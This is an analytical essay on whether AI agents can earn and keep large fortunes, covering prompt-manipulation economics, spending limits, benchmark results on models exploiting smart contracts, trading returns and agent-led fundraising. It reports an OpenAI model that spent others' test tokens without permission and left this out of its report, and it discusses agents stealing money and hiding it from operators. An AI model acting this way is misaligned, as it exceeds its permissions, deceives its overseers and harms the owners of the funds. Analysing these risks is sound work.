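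The agent Lobstar Wilde lost more than that on paper without being hacked. Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, had given it about $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and the goal of turning that into $1 million. Coin360 reports that fans had also sent it about 5% of the supply of a memecoin called LOBSTAR. On 22 February 2026, a stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300, for a medical expense, and it sent him all 52.4 million of its LOBSTAR coins.

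Pash says in DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* that a session reset had wiped the agent's memory, so it misjudged its balance. An X user quoted by ForkLog thinks the agent meant to send 52,439 coins and was off by a factor of 1,000. Both explanations could be true. Requiring a person to approve any payment above $1,000 would have prevented the loss in either case.

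DEXTools values the gift at about $250,000 and Coin360 at about $442,000. The lower figure fits the X user's theory better, because it would make 52,439 coins worth about $250, close to the $300 requested. The higher figure may be from slightly later, since the price rose soon after the gift. The recipient sold at once and got only about $40,000, because his sale pushed the price down. Within hours, the agent was giving other people $500 in coins for tasks such as throwing a stone into a river.

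### What an attack costs and what it brings in

Suppose an attempt to trick an agent costs *a* and works with probability *q*, and a success empties the agent's balance *B*. On average, an attempt makes money if

*q* × *B* > *a*

At Freysa's final price, a player needed an almost 1% chance of winning the $45,000 prize to break even. Only one message in 482 worked, and at that rate each message would have been worth an average of $93. The high price therefore discouraged anyone who was just guessing.

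Freysa charged more per attempt as its fund grew, but anyone can email an ordinary agent for free. An attacker then pays only to write the message, however rich the agent is. If that costs $1, the agent must become harder to trick in proportion to its balance to keep attacks unprofitable. The table compares this with paying a person $50,000 a year to check every payment.

| Agent's balance | Success rate above which a $1 attempt pays | Yearly cost of the checker, as a share of the balance |
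|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000% |
| $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.5% |

If an agent gives in once in 100,000 attempts and each attempt costs $1, attacking it is unprofitable while it has $1,000, because each attempt brings in a cent on average. If it has $10 million, an attacker would spend about $100,000 on average to get that money.

Rich agents can afford much better protection, though. The checker would be far too expensive for an agent with $1,000 but cheap for one with $10 million. The checker can also make mistakes, but an attacker would have to fool both the person and the agent.

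A spending limit is even cheaper. If the agent can pay out only $200 before someone notices, *B* is effectively $200, even if the owner has millions. At odds of one in 100,000, a $1 attempt brings in a fifth of a cent on average. The limit works only if the agent can't raise it, because otherwise the attacker will ask it to do that first.

### When the agent is the thief

Agents could also steal money. Researchers have measured this with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules without anyone's approval. In simulations by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, three models together took up to $4.6 million from contracts that real thieves had robbed in 2025. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated versions of 12 later thefts. In *CyberChainBench*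 (2026), which used 200 cases, GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million and Claude Opus 4.7 took $45.5 million.

Cheng and colleagues found that the amount Anthropic's recent models stole in simulation doubled every 0.7 months. This trend should not be extrapolated very far, because the amount stolen depends mainly on how much money the contracts hold. In Xiao and colleagues' test, two flaws accounted for 92% of the value. Mythos Preview successfully exploited every contract it faced, so a better model would have had no additional contracts to exploit.

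Researchers had also chosen those contracts because they were known to have flaws. When Xiao and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 2,849 newer contracts without known flaws, it found two ways to steal a total of $3,694. Running the model cost $3,476, which left $218. A model today would probably do better, but it would compete with people looking for the same flaws. A volunteer rescued the money at risk from one of the two flaws and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a real thief used it to take about $1,000.

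In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had used someone else's test tokens without permission to pay the fees for a coding task, and had left this out of its final report (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). The incident is evidence that agents may break rules about money, but hardly evidence that they hoard it, since the tokens had no cash value and the model spent them on the task.

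People can also use AI to steal. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has warned of AI-assisted attacks that trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). Such thefts may bring in large sums, but the money goes to the attackers, not their software.

### Taking money and keeping it

People whose money is stolen want it back. A bank can freeze the account that received it, and a card company can reverse a payment weeks later. Bottleneck Labs voided its agents' unjustified invoices before anyone had paid, and refunding a customer who had paid would have been almost as easy.

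Crypto transfers are harder to reverse, but stablecoin issuers and exchanges can see on the public ledger which coins to block. Sometimes a whole network stops, as the crypto network Hydration did after a theft of about $2.23 million. Hydration offered the thief 10% for returning the money, according to White, in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*. If the thief accepted, they would keep about $223,000.

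Thieves also face the gap between paper value and realisable value. White's *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* explains that someone who robbed three AI-themed crypto projects in a day made around $2.25 million, much less than the nominal price of the stolen tokens. Lobstar Wilde's beneficiary had the same difficulty with coins he had been given.

Some thieves evidently do get their money out. White's *Fusionist exploited for $1.87 million* describes a case in which a researcher traced about that much to Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's coins to hide where they came from. Victims are much less likely to recover coins that have gone through a mixer.

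An agent has more people to hide from than a human thief does. Its operator can read its files, and the company that runs the model may keep a record of everything it wrote. OpenAI discovered the use of the test tokens about three months later, in an audit of old runs. If an agent has a 5% chance each month of losing its stolen money to an owner, an operator or the police, it has only a 16% chance of keeping it for three years. Its chances may also get worse over time, because the ledger is permanent and investigators in 2030 will be able to search it with that year's models.

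Theft is therefore a poor way to start a fortune that has to grow for years. But an agent might steal a large sum and spend it within hours, and little of it could be recovered after the theft was detected.

### Do better models help the thief or the holder?

In tests, AI models have been better at exploiting flaws in smart contracts than at fixing them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that the best model in February 2026 exploited 72% of the flaws in EVMbench but fixed 41.5%. On the hard cases in *CyberChainBench*, the best repair score was 11.1%, while the top models' attack scores stayed above 25%.

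The exact percentages are doubtful. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) points out that most of the benchmark's cases were old enough for the models to have seen them in training. But models have improved at attacking since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on browser software. In May, Mythos Preview took full control in only 21 of the test's 41 cases.

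The holder of the money has a big advantage over a thief because the holder can check a contract first. Running GPT-5 on one contract cost $1.22 on average, so someone about to put $1 million into a contract could check it 100 times for $122. If the model finds a flaw, the holder doesn't need to know how to repair it and can keep the money elsewhere until somebody does. A thief who uses the same model a week later should find little that the holder missed.

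Thieves need either a better model than the contract owner's or an owner who hasn't checked the contract for flaws, and many owners haven't. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one faulty contract and found no way to reach the developer of the other. However, a thief can empty each contract only once. Income from theft might therefore jump when a much better model comes out, then fall as owners fix their contracts or lose their money. New contracts with new flaws would keep it above zero.

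Manipulation is harder to check for in advance, because an agent that deals with the public can't know what the next message will be. A better model should be harder to fool with a false rule or a forged document, but it can also help an attacker write a better forgery. Long's board documents worked even though, according to Stern, they were obviously AI-generated. If both sides have equally good models, the result probably depends more on spending limits, human approval and the security of the operator's accounts.

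Those protections conflict with an agent's independence. To put its money beyond anyone's reach, an agent would choose a wallet where no issuer, bank or operator can reverse a payment. If someone then tricked the agent into paying, nobody could recover the money.

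## What changes between thousands and billions of dollars

In the first season of the trading contest Alpha Arena, Qwen3 Max turned $10,000 into $12,231 in 17 days. If it repeated that return every 17 days and reinvested every gain, it would have $755,000 after one year, $57 million after two years and $1 billion after about 2.7 years. After six years it would have more than all the wealth in the world, so the return could not stay that high for that long.

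### Why the gains would not compound

The calculation treats the best of six results as typical. According to ForkLog's final balances, the six models together lost about 30% of their money, and at that rate $10,000 would shrink to less than a dollar in 15 months. DeepSeek, the only other model to make a profit, gained 4.9%, and at that rate $10,000 would take 11 years to reach $1 billion.

The answer also depends on when the contest ended. *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* (ShiZhen AI, 2025) reports that Qwen was up 32% after five days. Repeating that gain every five days would produce $1 billion in under seven months. Compounding turns small differences in the measured rate into huge differences in the projected total, so a few days of trading can support almost any forecast.

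The contest ran on Hyperliquid, where one trader's gain on a perpetual future is another trader's loss. Ignoring fees, other traders had to lose $2,231 for Qwen to make its 22% return. For the same return to take Qwen from $818 million to $1 billion, they would have to lose $182 million in 17 days.

As an agent's capital grows, it may not find enough traders to take the other side of its positions. MyToken puts all open bitcoin positions on Hyperliquid at up to $1.7 billion. At 20 times leverage, the most the contest allowed, an agent with $85 million could open a position that large by itself. It could use less leverage as it grew, but then the same move in bitcoin's price would bring a smaller return on its capital.

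Closing a big position is hard too. Blockworks Research (2026) examined a snapshot of orders that Hyperliquid's co-founder published in January 2026. It showed buy orders for 148 bitcoin at the five best prices, worth about $13 million at an assumed $90,000 per bitcoin. New orders keep arriving, so a patient seller could sell far more than that in a day, but the price might move first. Heavy trading doesn't guarantee many waiting orders. In *What Korea's chip crash showed about Hyperliquid's equity markets*, Armani (2026) reports that traders exchanged $21.8 billion of bets on the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix on Hyperliquid in July, although few orders were waiting at any moment.

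Finally, other traders would respond to larger positions. Hyperliquid keeps its records on a public blockchain, and Glassnode's *Pressure Points* uses them to map the prices at which the exchange would forcibly close the largest bitcoin positions. A rival who sees the market near such a price can try to push it the rest of the way, though a $10,000 position wouldn't be worth the effort.

### Limits that shrink and limits that grow

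Some limits get looser as an agent gets richer:

| Limit | With $10,000 | With $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs, such as a server at $10 a day | 37% of the money each year | Practically nothing |
| Lack of a track record | Strangers have no reason to trust the agent | It can pay in advance or leave a deposit |
| Room in the market | Its orders hardly move prices | It may struggle to find enough people to trade with |
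| Banks, tax offices and regulators | They have little reason to look | They ask where the money came from and who is responsible for it |
| Rivals | Nobody copies it | Firms study what it does and copy it |
| Thieves | They can gain at most $10,000 | They can afford to spend millions on one attempt |
| The operator | May let it spend freely | Will probably want to approve large payments |

A simple formula combines a limit that shrinks with one that grows. Suppose an agent's yearly return on capital *K* is

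*g* − *F*/*K* − *d* × *K*

where *g* is the return it would get with no costs and unlimited room, *F* is its fixed yearly cost, and *d* measures how quickly its own trades spoil its prices. Let *g* be 30% and *F* be $3,650, the cost of the server, and let every additional $10 million lower the return by one percentage point.

| Capital | Yearly return | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −6.5% | −$650 |
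| $100,000 | 26.3% | $26,300 |
| $1 million | 29.5% | $295,000 |
| $10 million | 29.0% | $2.9 million |
| $100 million | 20.0% | $20 million |
| $300 million | 0% | About $0 |

A small trial of this agent would be a poor guide to how it performs with more money. It loses money with $10,000, so someone who tested it with that amount might give up on a good investment. It makes 29% with $10 million, but its profit peaks at $22.5 million a year with $150 million invested, so someone who saw the 29% return might expect far too much from $300 million.

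Official scrutiny tends to increase at set thresholds. Since the 1970s, American law has required investment managers with at least $100 million in listed shares to report their holdings every quarter, and anyone who buys more than 5% of a listed company has to disclose it. Rivals can use these reports to copy their investments. A bank that sees a customer's balance go from $10,000 to $57 million in two years will want an explanation, and it may freeze the account until it gets a satisfactory one.

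With growth like Qwen's, a 30% tax on each year's gains would delay reaching a billion dollars by only about three months. The bigger difficulty for an agent is that a person or company has to declare the money as theirs on a tax return.

### Other people's money

People usually reach very large sums by persuading others to trust them with money. A fund manager who invests $100 million of clients' money, earns 10% on it, and charges the traditional 2% of the capital plus 20% of the gains receives $4 million a year. To make $4 million from their own savings at the same 10%, the manager would need $40 million. An agent that could attract investors might therefore skip most of the compounding it would need to grow its own savings.

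The best evidence that an agent can do much of this persuading comes from Polsia, a start-up that sells software that sets up and runs small businesses. In May 2026 it raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation. Schneider (2026), in *The Closest Thing Yet to Sam Altman's One-Person Unicorn*, reports that Polsia's own agent chose which investors to approach, wrote to them, scheduled calls and answered their detailed questions about the company. The founder, Ben Cera (Ben Broca in some reports), is the only person who works there. He wrote, "I just showed up for signatures," according to Noqta's *Polsia Raises $30M as Its AI Autonomously Runs 7,600 Businesses* (2026).

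He also joined the final calls, and investors had reason to trust him regardless of the agent, since he had already built a business with $100 million in revenue for another company. One of the investors, Tony Conrad of True Ventures, presents the deal as a bet on a solo founder, calling it "the kind of founding moment True was built for" (Conrad, *Polsia*). The fundraising also demonstrated the product. Investors deciding whether an agent can run a company learn something when it handles their emails well, but they would learn much less from those emails about a business that sells funeral programmes.

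Lyzr, another company that sells agents, similarly used its own agent to help raise money. The agent answered questions from more than 130 investors, according to *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round* (Dina, 2026). Lyzr says the investors expressed about $400 million of interest, but the round had not closed by July. In Lyzr's previous round, people took over after the early outreach.

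Feltsense has come closer to offering investors a stake in companies run by agents. It announced that it had raised $5.1 million to build "agentic founders" and that it eventually wants tens of thousands of them (Feltsense, 2026). Feltsense will own the companies these agents start, but the agents may sell shares to outsiders. In February this was still a plan, and the $5.1 million went to Feltsense itself.

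Other investors have made the same choice. Nous Research raised $90 million for its Hermes agent, a sum its chief executive called "modest" by current standards (Dina, 2026, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*). Naïve raised $28.5 million for tools that let agents run businesses. The General Intelligence Company raised $8.7 million and hoped that by 2026 it could show a software company run entirely by agents (Bowden, 2025, *The General Intelligence Company Raises $8.7M to Fully Automate Businesses*). Together with Polsia and Feltsense, these companies raised about $162 million, and all five have people in charge.

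The memecoin ai16z may be the closest example to large outside investment in an agent, since buyers thought they were backing an AI-run venture fund. When the price collapsed, a law firm sued the human founder.

### Could a good record replace a lawsuit?

Investors provide money in return for a promise of future returns, so they want ways to enforce that promise. Shareholders get a legal claim on a company's profits and usually a vote on who runs it. American law also lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue the company and its directors if the prospectus contains serious false statements. An AI agent could write an excellent prospectus, but if the agent misled investors, they could sue only the people or companies behind it.

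By the earlier estimate, an agent that beats the market by 10% a year with 15% volatility needs about nine years of returns to show skill rather than luck. A human manager can build such a record over a career, but an agent's operator will want to switch to a better model long before nine years pass. Investors would then have to decide whether the old model's record is evidence of the new one's skill.

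Track records are also easier to fake with agents. An operator could start 1,024 copies that each bet on ten coin tosses. On average, one copy would get all ten right, and the operator could show investors only that copy's record.

Investors worry about honesty as well as skill, because a skilled manager can still run off with the money. As with someone paid to hold an agent's bank account, fees alone may not keep the manager honest. At the same 10% discount rate, fees of 4% a year are worth only 40% of what the manager could steal, whatever the fund's size. The threat of prison helps deter human managers. An agent may have no wish to steal, but its operator might, and a record of handling $10,000 honestly is weak evidence of how either would handle $100 million.

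Software could replace some of this protection. A smart contract can let an agent trade with investors' money while allowing only the investors to withdraw it. The agent could still cheat by selling too cheaply to an accomplice, so the contract would also need rules about prices. An agent could also put $10 million of its own alongside $90 million from investors and agree to bear the first losses. The fund could then lose 10% before the investors lost anything.

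These arrangements suit trading, where a program can check every transaction. They would be of little use for the solar project Andreessen imagined, where investors would pay a builder and wait years for a return. If the builder disappeared, somebody would have to go to court. Pension funds have a further problem, because their trustees owe legal duties to the members and could be sued for giving the savings to a manager whom nobody can hold responsible.

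### Money that reaches AI through firms

The ready-capital reading looks much stronger if it doesn't require an agent to have its own wallet. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, and *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. The offering raised about 500 times as much as the five agent start-ups did together.

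Customers pay Anthropic for work that Claude does, and investors pay for work they expect later models to do. Anthropic then spends much of this money on more AI. Nolan reports spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A firm can therefore earn money from AI, legally hold it and spend it on more AI without the model needing a bank account.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $593 million every 77 hours. The five businesses that Claude ran in MMM-Bench took in $698 in the same time. Claude's abilities can't explain much of that gap, since customers were paying for the work of Claude models in both cases. Anthropic has an established name, enforceable contracts and years of customer relationships. Demand for AI's work is clearly enormous, so the small trials were better evidence of how hard it is for an unknown seller to meet that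 demand than of how much demand there is.

This supports half of the ready-capital reading. Capital flows readily to AI as a product, but Claude receives no share of the $17 billion, and people at Anthropic decide how to spend it. The distinction would matter less if those people began to approve whatever Claude proposed. Agents could then direct billions without raising any money themselves, which is close to what Mowshowitz expects competition between firms to cause. Revenue figures don't measure how far that has gone, because they would be the same whoever made the decisions.

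The same accounts show how growth makes some limits worse. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its operating expenses by $6.9 billion, which turned a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. About $2 billion of the expenses were non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, expenses still rose by about 91 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Anthropic mainly blamed computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts. It also lost about $600 million of revenue to price reductions and discounts, which Nolan suggests may be due to competitors' price cuts.

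### Many good agents, or one far ahead

Suppose a job is worth $1,000 to each customer. The best agent can do it at a cost of $50, and the next-best seller can do it at a cost of $400. The best agent can charge just under $400, and with a million customers it makes a profit of about $350 million. Then rivals get a better model and can do the job for $60. The best agent now has to charge just under $60, and its profit falls to about $10 million, although it works as well as before.

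Each job still creates $950 of value after the agent's costs, but the agent now keeps about $10 of it instead of $350, and the customer gains about $940 instead of $600. When thousands of agents are equally good, as in freelance work, nearly all the gain goes to customers and to the owners of things all the agents need and can't easily copy, such as computing, advertising space and a trusted name, so an average agent could become far more capable every year without getting richer.

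An agent far ahead of the others would face the same markets but could keep the $350 for each job. The size of each market would also limit it less, because it could find more strategies. The trading agent in the earlier formula could make at most $22.5 million a year from one strategy, but an agent that found 45 such strategies could make about $1 billion. If a thousand agents were equally good, competition among them would remove most of that profit.

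A large lead is worth more in selling than in trading. Customers gain from dealing with a brilliant seller, so more of them come, whereas traders lose to a brilliant trader, and some will stop trading or offer worse prices once they suspect that one is in the market. A lead also doesn't exempt a company from scrutiny by banks and regulators, who may well look harder at an unknown company that suddenly dominates dozens of markets.

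The episodes since 2023 are much more informative about the crowded case, where many people have similar models, than about a model that nobody else has. Their agents ran on models that other people could rent or download, or on modified versions of them. Even a run of failures among these agents would be weak evidence about how much an exclusive model could earn. Turbo's or GOAT's success doesn't show that an exclusive model would earn a fortune either, since neither coin rose because its AI was more capable than everyone else's.

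The most likely owner of a big lead is a developer with an unreleased model, and the lead might last only months. Even at Qwen's impossible growth rate, $10,000 would grow to only $87,000 in six months. An agent with so little time would need to start with a lot of money, which its developer could supply. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If it put an agent in charge of a tenth of that, the agent would immediately control more than $14 billion, but Anthropic could take the money back the next day.
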